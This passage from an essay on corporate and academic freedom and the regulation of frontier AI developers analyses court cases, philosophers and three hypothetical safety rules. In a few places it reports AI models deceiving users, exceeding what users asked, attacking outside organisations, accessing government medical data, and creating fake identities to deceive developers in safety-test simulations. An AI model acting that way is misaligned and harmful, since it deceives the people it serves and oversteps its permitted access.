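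Someone who thinks that only people have rights could also accept Lin's ruling on speech. Lin cites a brief in which 38 people who work on AI said that the government's measures discouraged professionals from debating the risks of frontier models. Trade associations said that their members feared similar treatment. Whether or not the government had wronged Anthropic itself, these people had an interest in speaking freely and the public had an interest in hearing them. Those interests are a reason to let companies criticise safety laws without fear of punishment. They are also a reason to favour some disclosure duties, since outsiders can hardly debate the risks of a company's models if it keeps its test results secret.

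## Whether seeking profit weakens a company's claim

Critics of corporate rights often point out that companies act for money, but they use this fact to make three different arguments, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest. Some think competition determines what a company says and does, so nobody in the company is exercising any freedom. Others think commerce serves fewer of the purposes that make freedom valuable. Others distrust a seller's opinion of its own product.

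### Whether competition leaves a company any choice

In a 1976 article on commercial speech, the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker made the best-known case that seeking profit weakens a company's claim. He thought freedom of speech protects people's ability to express and act on their own values. A company in a competitive market has to say whatever sells, because if its managers let their values reduce profit, it will lose business to companies whose managers do not. An advertisement for soap would therefore read much the same whoever ran the company. Baker concluded that restricting such advertising takes away nobody's liberty.

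Justice Byron White relied on a similar idea two years later in his dissent from *Bellotti*, the ruling that let a bank campaign against an income tax. He wrote that the messages of profit-making corporations do not result from individual choice and do nothing for self-expression. He accepted that the First Amendment covers these messages, because listeners may learn something, but he would have let states restrict them more than the speech of individuals. He made exceptions for the press and for corporations whose members share a cause. He argued that shareholders in an ordinary business do not share a set of political views and remain free to campaign on their own.

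White's dissent would not help a state that wanted to keep developers out of debates on AI policy. The law he voted to uphold exempted ballot measures that materially affected a company's business, as a measure on frontier models clearly would.

The obvious reply to Baker and White is that people write a great deal of protected speech for money. Fyodor Dostoevsky dictated *The Gambler* in less than a month in 1866, because missing the deadline would have let a publisher print his work for nine years without paying him. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects films made for profit, as it does books and newspapers sold for profit. Baker argued that the Constitution mentions the press separately and protects it for the job it does, which covers newspapers but not novelists. He could reply that the market determines what an advertisement says, while the publisher set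 only Dostoevsky's deadline, but this is a difference of degree. Candidates for office also face fierce competition and lose if they won't say what voters want to hear, yet American law protects campaign speeches as strongly as any other speech.

Baker's argument also depends on how much choice competition leaves companies, which varies between industries. Only a few companies build frontier models, and in autumn 2026 two of them held back when they could have gone ahead.

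### OpenAI and Anthropic hold back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was held back because it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have wanted.

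On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

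These decisions count against Baker only if they cost the companies money. OpenAI's probably did, at least at first. The journalist Jasper Jackson notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But a model that misleads its users is a poor product, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked several outside organisations. Another attack might have cost the company more than a missed launch. OpenAI also plans to build later versions on the same base model, so the money it spent on training that model has not been wasted.

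It is even less clear that Anthropic lost anything by the delay, since its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of Amodei's announcement. A follower of Baker could say that caution was good business. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, partly because some of the news was already public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on 19 November that the company's prospectus, which describes the company to investors before it sells them shares, had disclosed a delay of more than a month.

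The delay also seems to have achieved little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that modelling by the AI Futures Project, a research group, gives a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views could be right, because Anthropic may lose ground to its rivals by starting late, while its continuing research means the field hardly slows down.

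Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a much more powerful new model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that following this rule while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates are far larger than the one for the six-week delay, so the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much a company gives up for safety.

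The two decisions suggest that frontier developers have some choice from month to month. They provide less evidence about whether a developer could forgo profit for years, and Baker had that longer-term pressure in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes accepts a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. That record is more consistent with a company that has limited choice than with Baker's picture of one that has none.

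If a company excuses a hasty release by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise have taken its place, it weakens its own claim that regulation would restrict its liberty. If the excuse is true, the release was not a free expression of the company's values, and a rule binding the company and all its rivals would take little freedom from it. Such a rule could even increase its freedom by letting it act on safety concerns without losing its place. Amodei wants legislation of this kind, though an American law would still leave competition from China.

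### Whether commerce is a less valuable use of freedom

In *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that people need free speech because they are thinkers. They develop their thoughts by expressing them and hearing other people's, and nobody can know them well unless they can say what they think. On this view, advertising and most other business speech have a weaker claim to protection, because commercial pressure tends to separate what a company says from what anyone there sincerely thinks. Shiffrin allows that such speech may still deserve protection for other reasons, such as its usefulness to listeners.

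Shiffrin's argument applies to some of a company's activities more than others. A paper by scientists who believe their findings is the work of thinkers even if their employer hopes to profit from it, while a slogan on a sales page usually isn't. Amodei's essays are a mixed case. He publishes them on his own website, and in the latest he explains why he left biology for AI before turning to the laws he wants. But the essays may also help his company, since he writes that many of its staff joined because it was known for responsible practices. Shiffrin's argument could still protect the essays fully, because Amodei appears to be explaining what he thinks. It would not similarly protect a decision to sell a model.

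The law professor Martin Redish has defended commercial speech since 1971 on the basis of its value to the audience. He argued that people govern their own lives largely through private choices, including what to buy, and that product information helps them do this much as political news helps them vote. He later added that the law takes sides when it protects a product's critics more than its seller. For example, Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared, days before Anthropic's listing, that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The First Amendment fully protects that statement, but if Anthropic answered it in an advertisement, a court might apply the lower protection of *Central Hudson*.

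Critics accused Nike of using factories that mistreated workers, and the company denied it in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that these denials were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to help sell its products. Nike could therefore be sued for false advertising. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue.

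Redish is right that this can make a debate lopsided. But a seller usually knows much more about its product than its critics do, and asks customers to rely on what it says. Those are good reasons to hold a developer responsible for false statements about its own safety tests, but they don't justify giving its views on AI policy less protection than those of the Center for AI Safety.

The Supreme Court has also given a practical reason for protecting advertising less. In *Virginia Pharmacy*, it said that regulation is unlikely to frighten companies out of advertising, because they need it to make a profit. This reason does not apply to safety reports, which bring in few sales. A developer that feared punishment for every mistake might write as little as the law allowed. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excusing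 those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

The political philosopher John Tomasi rejects the idea that commerce is a lesser use of freedom. John Rawls, whose theory Tomasi revises, counted choosing an occupation and owning personal property among the basic liberties, but not owning a business. In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), Tomasi argues that this leaves out much of what people do to shape their own lives. His example is Amy, a college dropout who works as a pet groomer and eventually opens her own shop. Tomasi thinks running the shop is an achievement that expresses who she is, and that a society that treated her freedom to run it as unimportant would fail to respect her.

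Tomasi's account of Amy's shop is convincing, and it probably applies to the founders of an AI company as well. But it concerns people's lives, so it is weakest for a large company whose shareholders have never met and mostly want a return. Germany's Constitutional Court drew much the same distinction when it gave large enterprises less occupational freedom than small firms. Self-authorship has limits even for Amy. If the city bans a flea treatment that poisons the neighbours' children, she loses some control over her shop but is still the author of her life. The same could be true of an AI company's founders if they had to test a model before selling it. Tomasi would require a much stronger reason than Rawls would for permanently banning the whole business.

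### Whether to trust a seller's opinion of its own product

Profit also gives a developer a reason to underestimate the danger of a model it hopes to sell. This argument is about who should judge a model's safety, and it applies even to a company with a valid right to do business. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to make it. OpenAI gains from having the best model on the market, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which trail it, have even more to gain from rushing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar case against letting Amodei set the pace of development, since his company was preparing to sell shares and was, in Karpf's view, winning the race. A rule that slowed everyone down might also help the leader stay ahead.

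Anthropic acknowledges that profit and safety can conflict. EconoTimes reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, says that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute.

OpenAI's conduct shows why outsiders might want to check. According to Jackson, its agents gained access to medical data held by the Australian government, and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. On the day OpenAI confirmed it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive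 software developers. OpenAI may have had good reasons to sell one model and hold back the other, but customers had to trust that it did.

A defender of companies can answer that seeking profit also gives developers a reason to be careful, since a developer that causes a disaster may lose its customers or go bankrupt. This is true of ordinary defects, such as a coding assistant that deletes files, because the developer soon hears about them and pays for them. The argument is much less reassuring for a catastrophe that would cost many times what the developer owns. Regulators can have bad motives too, but that does not make a developer impartial about the product it sells.

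The better reply is that a profit motive can reduce trust in a company without reducing its rights. A criminal defendant has an obvious interest in being acquitted, and jurors may discount the defendant's testimony for that reason, but the defendant still has a right to testify. Similarly, a state can decline to accept a developer's safety report at face value while leaving the developer free to publish it and to argue against the state's conclusions. Distrust is a reason for outside testing and access to the evidence, but not for silencing the company.

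Distrust of companies may also support giving officials the final decision. Lifland expects disputed judgment calls and many other problems if the government can block a model, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. Amodei supports the same power in his November essay, provided officials follow a well-defined procedure. His support as Anthropic's chief executive doesn't prove that the rule is justified, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that any outside check on its decisions shows contempt for its freedom.

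### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and salaried researchers

A nonprofit has no shareholders to satisfy, and if its members joined to promote a cause, the reasoning in White's dissent would support treating its speech much like theirs. But it may still compete for donations and staff. Scientists at a nonprofit laboratory might also overlook a technology's dangers for reasons unrelated to money, such as wanting to be first with a discovery or strongly believing that they must build the technology before someone worse does. A state that exempted nonprofits from outside testing would be ignoring these other sources of bias.

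Public benefit corporations fall between ordinary for-profit companies and nonprofits. Their directors must weigh other interests besides profit, which gives them some legal protection if they turn down a profitable release. Anthropic told investors that these duties might reduce the value of their shares. But the duties do not remove competition, and directors who own shares still gain when the price rises. A better way to judge a company's safety decisions is to ask what the people making them stand to gain. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, has authority over certain board seats and is meant to have trustees with no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they decide safety questions. Each arrangement is a reason to trust the company's judgment somewhat more, but it does not strengthen the company's right to release a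 model.

Earning a salary makes little difference to researchers' own freedom. University professors earn salaries too. Employment affects researchers mainly through the employer's control over their work. When Anthropic moved more than 100 people from building models to safety work, the company chose the new subject, though some of them may have welcomed it. Baker's argument therefore has some force for what researchers produce on instruction, but very little for what they conclude from that work. OpenAI was paying its testers when they raised the concerns that stopped a profitable launch.

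Researchers may also find it easier to speak freely once they no longer depend on the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and, according to Nolan, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. His former colleagues have the same moral right to speak, but if they own shares in the company, readers have some reason to check what they write about its safety, as they would a statement from the company.

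## Academic freedom of institutions and whether company labs share it

Institutional academic freedom is a university's claim to decide academic matters without interference from the state. American judges have endorsed some version of it since 1957. AI developers also employ scientists, run experiments and publish papers. A developer might therefore argue that a rule on training or testing models intrudes on its laboratory much as a political test for professors intrudes on a university. Whether the comparison works depends on why universities have this freedom and whether it belongs to them or to their scholars.

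### The scholar's freedom and the university's

Academic freedom began as a claim by scholars. Nineteenth-century German professors called it *Lehrfreiheit*, the freedom to teach, do research and publish without rebuke from church or state. In 1915 a committee of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) adapted the idea to the United States, where trustees from outside the academy controlled most universities. The Fourth Circuit's *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000) recounts that the committee claimed a right to report findings without punishment by any authority "within or beyond the institution". The committee meant this as a professional norm, justified by its usefulness in the search for truth, not as a constitutional right.

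The committee included authorities within the institution because a university can itself interfere with its scholars. Suppose a chemistry department denies a researcher tenure because her colleagues think her work is poor. If she sues, she will appeal to her academic freedom, and the university will appeal to its own freedom to judge her work. According to a legal textbook quoted in the AAUP's *Academic Freedom of Professors and Institutions*, scholars and universities usually stood together against the state in the 1950s and 1960s, but most cases since the early 1970s have set them against each other.

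### From Sweezy to Grutter

While investigating subversive activities, New Hampshire's attorney general questioned the Marxist economist Paul Sweezy about a guest lecture at the state university. Sweezy refused to answer some questions, and a court held him in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed this in *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), but the majority could not agree on a reason. Four justices praised academic freedom but ruled for Sweezy because the legislature had not clearly authorised the questions.

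Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by one colleague, relied on academic freedom itself. He took four freedoms from a statement by South African universities that were resisting segregation: a university should decide on academic grounds who teaches, what they teach, how they teach it and which students it admits. Frankfurter allowed an exception for reasons that are "exigent and obviously compelling". Preventing mass deaths would plainly qualify if the danger is real.

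In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), staff at the state university in Buffalo had refused to certify that they were not Communists, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the New York rules at issue by five votes to four. The decision's official summary calls academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment", which does not tolerate a "pall of orthodoxy" over the classroom. The winners were individual teachers, though later judges have cited the case in support of universities' rights.

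The claim to academic freedom became clearly institutional in disputes over admissions. In *Bakke* (1978), Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a university's academic freedom includes choosing its students, and that a medical school could therefore seek a diverse class, though not by reserving places for particular races. In *Grutter* (2003), a majority of the Court deferred to the University of Michigan Law School's judgment that diversity was essential to its teaching. In 2023, the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and refused to defer to either university's account of why it needed them. Because this deference can disappear when a majority of justices doubts an institution's reasons, it is a weak basis for a right.

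*University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990) is less famous but closer to a dispute over AI safety reports. A federal agency was investigating whether the university had denied a professor tenure because of her sex and national origin, and it demanded other scholars' confidential letters assessing her work. The university objected that disclosure would make reviewers less frank and so damage its freedom to choose its teachers. All nine justices rejected this because the agency was not telling the university whom to appoint and the effect on reviewers was speculative. If a university must hand over its peer reviews to an agency investigating discrimination, a developer will struggle to argue that academic freedom lets it withhold an incident report from an emergency office.

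### Why the right might belong to the institution

In 1989 the law professor J. Peter Byrne complained that academic freedom "floats in the law, picking up decisions as a hull does barnacles", a line two federal appeals courts have since quoted. He proposed treating the constitutional right as mainly the university's. Ordinary free speech law forbids officials to judge a speaker's competence, so anyone may deny on a street corner that atoms exist. But a chemistry department must judge competence whenever it appoints someone. If courts reviewed each appointment as possible censorship, judges with no training in chemistry would end up deciding who is a good chemist. Byrne therefore wanted courts to protect the university's core academic decisions from the state and mostly stay out of its disputes with professors. However, he thought a university that does not respect its own scholars' freedom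 should not be able to claim institutional academic freedom.

Paul Horwitz extended this approach in his 2013 book *First Amendment Institutions*. He argued that universities, newspapers, churches and libraries are part of the structure of public debate and have long-standing norms for governing themselves, so courts should usually let them do so within their own fields. An AI developer could try to claim the same deference because its models now shape a good deal of public debate and it has written safety policies. But a company writes those policies itself and can usually rewrite them, whereas journals, professional societies and rival departments all help decide what counts as sound scholarship, so no single university controls it.

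In *Urofsky*, the Fourth Circuit went further than Byrne. Virginia had barred state employees from viewing sexually explicit material on state computers unless the head of their agency approved it for a research project. Six professors at public colleges sued, although none had asked for permission. Judge William Wilkins wrote for the majority that any special right of academic freedom "inheres in the University, not in individual professors". He read *Sweezy* and *Keyishian* as being about harm to universities, and noted that the Supreme Court had never struck down a state regulation for infringing a right to academic freedom.

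Wilkins was right that the Supreme Court had been vague, but his reading of *Sweezy* is strained. He wrote that for Frankfurter the harm fell entirely on the university, but Frankfurter also worried about measures that would check "the ardor and fearlessness of scholars", and Sweezy himself faced jail. The result in *Urofsky* is also odd, because the legislature had imposed the rule and the colleges that supposedly held the right were parts of the same state. A public college may be unable to use such a right against the legislature that governs it, just as American cities cannot invoke the Fourteenth Amendment against their own state. According to the AAUP, at least six other federal appeals courts have recognised that the First Amendment protects the academic freedom of professors at state universities.

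The Eleventh Circuit divided authority better in *Pernell v. Lamb* (2026). A Florida law barred professors at public universities from endorsing eight ideas about race and sex in class, though they could criticise them. A university that knowingly failed to correct violations could lose part of its funding, which for the University of South Florida was about $73 million in one year. Florida argued that because it paid the professors, their classroom speech was its own. On 7 July the court rejected this argument 2–1 and kept the law blocked while the case continues. Judge Britt Grant accepted an earlier ruling that academic freedom is not an independent right, but gave it weight in deciding how far ordinary freedom of speech protects teaching. She also stressed that universities keep their authority to choose courses and discipline staff, and that the precedents Florida cited gave this authority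 to universities, not to legislatures.

Grant called Florida's rule "a breathtaking assertion of power". Private companies routinely apply much the same rule, and they can legally do so because the First Amendment binds only government and an employer may generally decide what its staff say in their work. A researcher at an AI company therefore has no constitutional claim if a manager blocks a paper. Professors at private universities have no such claim either, but most have tenure or a contract that promises academic freedom.

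### Harvard and the federal government

Harvard's dispute with the Trump administration has tested what the government may demand in return for research money. On 11 April 2025, officials told the university it could keep its federal funding if it audited the viewpoints of its students and staff, hired and admitted a "critical mass" of people to change the balance of viewpoints, and closed its diversity programmes. Harvard refused on 14 April. Within hours the government froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts, and it began terminating grants after Harvard sued.

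In the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Opinion and Order on Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard, finding that the government had cut Harvard's funding in retaliation. She held that Harvard's rejection of the government's letter was protected because Harvard had refused in order to keep control of who teaches, what they teach and who may study there, and had said so. The government had argued that the letter was an opening offer and that turning down an offer is not speech. Officials said they were fighting antisemitism, but their records did not show that they had gathered any data about it at Harvard or weighed the value of any grant before the freeze. Burroughs also said that the funded research had little connection to discrimination against Jews, according to Casey and Thanawala's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore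 Trump administration funding cuts to Harvard* (2026).

Burroughs ruled separately that the government had imposed an unconstitutional condition. According to Harvard's *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2026), this part of her decision forbids the government to make funding depend on the university adopting the government's preferred mix of viewpoints. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Judgment* (2025), entered on 20 October, permanently bars the government from cutting Harvard's funding in retaliation for protected speech. It also bars cuts over alleged discrimination unless officials follow the procedure in Title VI, the civil rights law that governs federally funded programmes. Officials may still conduct proper investigations of Harvard.

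The government appealed. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 5 October the government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, said there is "no First Amendment right to money" and that the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes, should rule on the terminated grants. He conceded that Harvard could legitimately object to government intrusion on its courses and curriculum. The three judges seemed sceptical of his argument, and Judge Sandra Lynch observed that there had been no investigation or findings. They had not announced a decision by early December.

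Academic freedom helped Harvard less than one might expect, since Judge Rita Lin protected Anthropic from retaliation under nearly the same test without mentioning academic freedom. It mattered mainly because Burroughs cited it as a reason not to apply the more lenient *Pickering* test for government employees and contractors, and because it explains why Harvard's refusal of the government's terms counted as protected activity. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, treated Anthropic's refusal of a contract clause as a business disagreement. The refusals do differ, since Harvard was protecting its choice of teachers and students, while Anthropic was limiting what a customer could do with its product.

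The AAUP sued separately on behalf of professors, and the government answered that any harm to them came from Harvard's decisions about how to spend its remaining money. Burroughs disagreed because professors apply for the grants, the grants name them and pay for their laboratories, and losing one can keep a young researcher from getting tenure even if Harvard replaces the money. On appeal, the AAUP's *Plaintiffs Response Brief* (2026) argues that the professors' suit cannot be a contract dispute because they never signed Harvard's contracts.

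None of this prevents the government from attaching safety conditions to research money. A grant for training AI models could require the university to test them for dangerous capabilities, because the condition would concern the risks of the funded work. That reasoning would not justify cutting off money for cancer research because the university's AI laboratory had criticised a safety bill. Harvard's other disputes leave unclear what it must disclose. In November a judge dismissed a federal suit for its admissions data, but Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Harvard Admissions Data Suit For Now* reports that this was because officials had skipped required steps, not because the university was entitled to withhold the data.

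### What earns a university deference

Byrne's argument gives courts a reason to trust chemists about chemistry, but only if the chemists are in a position to judge well. The chemists themselves must decide, or an administrator's preference could pass for expert opinion. They must also publish, so that people elsewhere can find their mistakes. And whoever owns or funds the institution must not be able to punish them for an unwelcome result. Universities often fall short of this standard because departments follow fashions, some professors do secret military work, and donors have influence. Company laboratories can be measured against the same standard.

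Company scientists do submit work to their peers. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and company researchers publish many papers at the main AI conferences. But conference reviewers judge whether a paper's claims are sound, not whether the model behind it is safe to release. Company executives choose the projects and make the final decision on releases. To its credit, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers raised, but academic custom did not oblige their managers to listen.

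Publication has become more selective as the commercial stakes have grown. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and computing power out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2 with the paper in 2021, but it published the AlphaFold 3 paper in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code, which it released for academic use six months later, after scientists protested.

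The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions and in the companies included. Scores varied widely, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. A company can score low and still publish science, since several developers release detailed work on how to interpret and test models.

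Some of this secrecy is justified. Nobody, including a university, should publish a method for getting a model to design a pathogen. But a laboratory that keeps its work secret, even for good reasons, cannot argue that the state should defer to it because outside scientists will catch its errors, and its secrecy strengthens the case for confidential inspection.

Company laboratories do worst on independence. A tenured professor can publish a finding that embarrasses the university and keep her job, while most American companies can dismiss a researcher at any time for almost any reason. Arrangements such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the nonprofit that controls OpenAI do not solve this problem, because they make directors less dependent on shareholders but leave researchers dependent on managers. The profit motive adds to the pressure, but a nonprofit laboratory that could fire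 its scientists for their results would have the same problem.

Even a university with the strongest claim to academic freedom must follow safety rules. American universities need a federal licence to operate a research reactor and must register with the government to keep anthrax. These rules still leave a physics department free to decide which physicist to hire. Experts are the best judges of quality in their subject, but that does not entitle them to decide how much danger their neighbours should accept.

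### Partnerships between universities and companies

Universities and companies often work together, so a developer could try to claim the academic freedom of a university partner. In 1998 the Swiss company Novartis agreed to give a plant biology department at the University of California, Berkeley, $25 million over five years. In return it got the first chance to license a share of the department's discoveries and two of the five seats on the committee that divided the money. Outside reviewers later found fewer ill effects than critics had feared, but advised the university not to make such deals with whole departments. IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up a joint AI laboratory in 2017, with $240 million from IBM over ten years.

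Whether research is academic in the relevant sense depends less on the institution's name than on who can block publication. Company-sponsored work still qualifies if professors choose the questions and the sponsor may only delay publication briefly to file a patent. A university affiliation doesn't make the work academic if the company can veto the results. A regulator applying the RAISE Act's exemption for academic research would have to make this distinction if a company supplied the chips and engineers for a university's training run.

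American export controls already draw a similar distinction. They exempt "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but not if the researchers have accepted restrictions on publishing for commercial or security reasons. The exemption can therefore cover a company's scientists and may exclude a professor who signs a secrecy agreement. This is a sensible model for any research exemption in an AI law, but the rule was designed for sharing knowledge. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would pass a test of openness while making a catastrophe more likely, so an exemption would also need a limit on risk.

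### Research freedom in Germany

Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law declares that research and teaching are free. In 1973 the Constitutional Court defined research as any serious and planned attempt to find the truth, and held that the freedom belongs to everyone who does such work or wants to. It can therefore protect a chemist at a drug company as well as a professor. A company that organises research may also be able to claim it through Article 19(3), which extends suitable rights to organisations. Selling a finished product is not research, and German lawyers disagree about whether the freedom covers research that a company never intends to publish.

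A developer in Germany would have stronger protection against regulation if its work counted as research. Parliament may regulate how people practise an occupation for any reasonable public purpose, but Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, which protects research, contains no such permission. The state may therefore restrict research only to protect other interests of constitutional rank, such as life, health or property. A training run meant to answer a scientific question might qualify as research, but running a chatbot for paying customers would not. Many training runs have both scientific and commercial purposes, so a court would have to decide which part of the work a rule affected.

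The court's judgment of 24 November 2010 on genetic engineering shows how far this protection goes. The state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged a federal law that required a public register of the exact locations of fields with genetically modified crops. The law also imposed duties of care on people who handled the crops, and made growers liable, even without fault, if their plants mixed with a neighbour's harvest and the neighbour could no longer sell it as planned. Researchers had particular reason to object to the register, because activists had destroyed trial fields and could use it to find others.

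The court accepted that the law restricted research as well as property and occupational freedom, but upheld the entire law. The judges reasoned that genetic engineering alters the basic structures of life, and that its effects may be hard or impossible to reverse once modified organisms spread. Parliament could therefore act before scientists had proved that the crops were dangerous, and did not have to exempt research from liability.

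The parallel with AI is close in one respect, since nobody can recall published model weights either. It would support registration, duties of care and strict liability for frontier developers, even for models they described as experiments. It gives much less support to a ban, because the law let scientists plant trial crops if they accepted the conditions. A court that cares about proportionality would ask for stronger evidence before letting parliament ban a whole field of research.

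German law also accepts that researchers may have a duty to warn the public. In 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld, on a narrow reading, a Hesse state law that required university scholars to inform a university body if they learned of results that could seriously endanger life or health when used irresponsibly. The judges considered this duty compatible with the freedom to do research.

### When a laboratory silences its own scientists

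In December 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. If Google had a right to direct its research, it exercised that right by denying Gebru and her colleagues the freedom to publish the paper under their Google affiliation.

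Contracts can restrict what employees say even after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released former staff from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to enforce such agreements, and to let staff warn the public when internal channels fail.

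SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover only employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract or a threat to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The provisions do not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or publishes a paper. An engineer outside the safety team who notices that a test was rigged has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of illegal conduct.

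Byrne's condition for universities should apply to companies too. If a laboratory wants the state to respect its scientific judgment, it should first give its scientists a contractual right to publish and protect them from dismissal for what they find. Before publication, someone other than the manager whose project is at stake would briefly review the work for security and trade secrets. The state would then have a reason to defer to the laboratory on scientific questions, such as whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to, but could still decide how much risk the public should bear.

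## How the answer changes the case for three safety rules

Suppose a state is considering three rules for very large training runs. A publication rule would require anyone planning such a run to publish a safety framework, much as SB 53 requires of large developers. A licensing rule would require official approval before the run starts. A halt would ban all such runs until the legislature lifted it, though developers could still sell existing models and train smaller ones.

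A researcher employed by an AI company, a shareholder, the company itself and a laboratory at a private university all object to the rules. The table shows how strong each one's moral claim is before it is weighed against the danger. The state can override a weak claim for any ordinary public purpose, but it needs good evidence of serious danger to override a strong one.

| Claimant | Theory and its result | Publication rule | Licensing rule | Halt |
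|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Any theory: people have rights of their own | None, since the research continues | Weak: the work is delayed | Strong: a field of research closes |
| Shareholder | Any theory: people have rights of their own | None | Weak: returns may fall | Weak, apart from possible compensation |
| Company | Aggregate: it has its owners' rights | Weak: the owners must speak | Weak: their business is delayed | Moderate: they lose a line of business |
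| Company | Derivative: it may assert rights that people joined it to exercise | None | Weak: its researchers must wait | Strong, but only where it speaks for its researchers |
| University lab | Aggregate or derivative: it has its scholars' rights | None | Weak: its scholars must wait | Strong: they joined to do research |
| Company or university lab | Instrumental: its rights serve its audience | None, since readers learn more | Weak: the audience must wait | Moderate: the audience loses future models and findings |
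| Company or university lab | Group agent: if it can deserve blame, it should get a hearing | A hearing before any penalty | A hearing on its own application | None, since nobody is accusing it |
| Company or university lab | Concession: the state sets its terms | None | None | None |
| University lab | Institutional academic freedom: it decides academic matters | None | Weak, unless officials judge the merit of the science | Strong: it loses a subject |

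The researcher's and the shareholder's claims don't change from one theory to another, because their rights predate their involvement with the company. Someone who fully accepts concession theory can still think that a halt wrongs the researcher. The theories differ only about organisations' claims, and mostly about the halt. Hardly any of them supports a serious objection to requiring a company to publish a framework.

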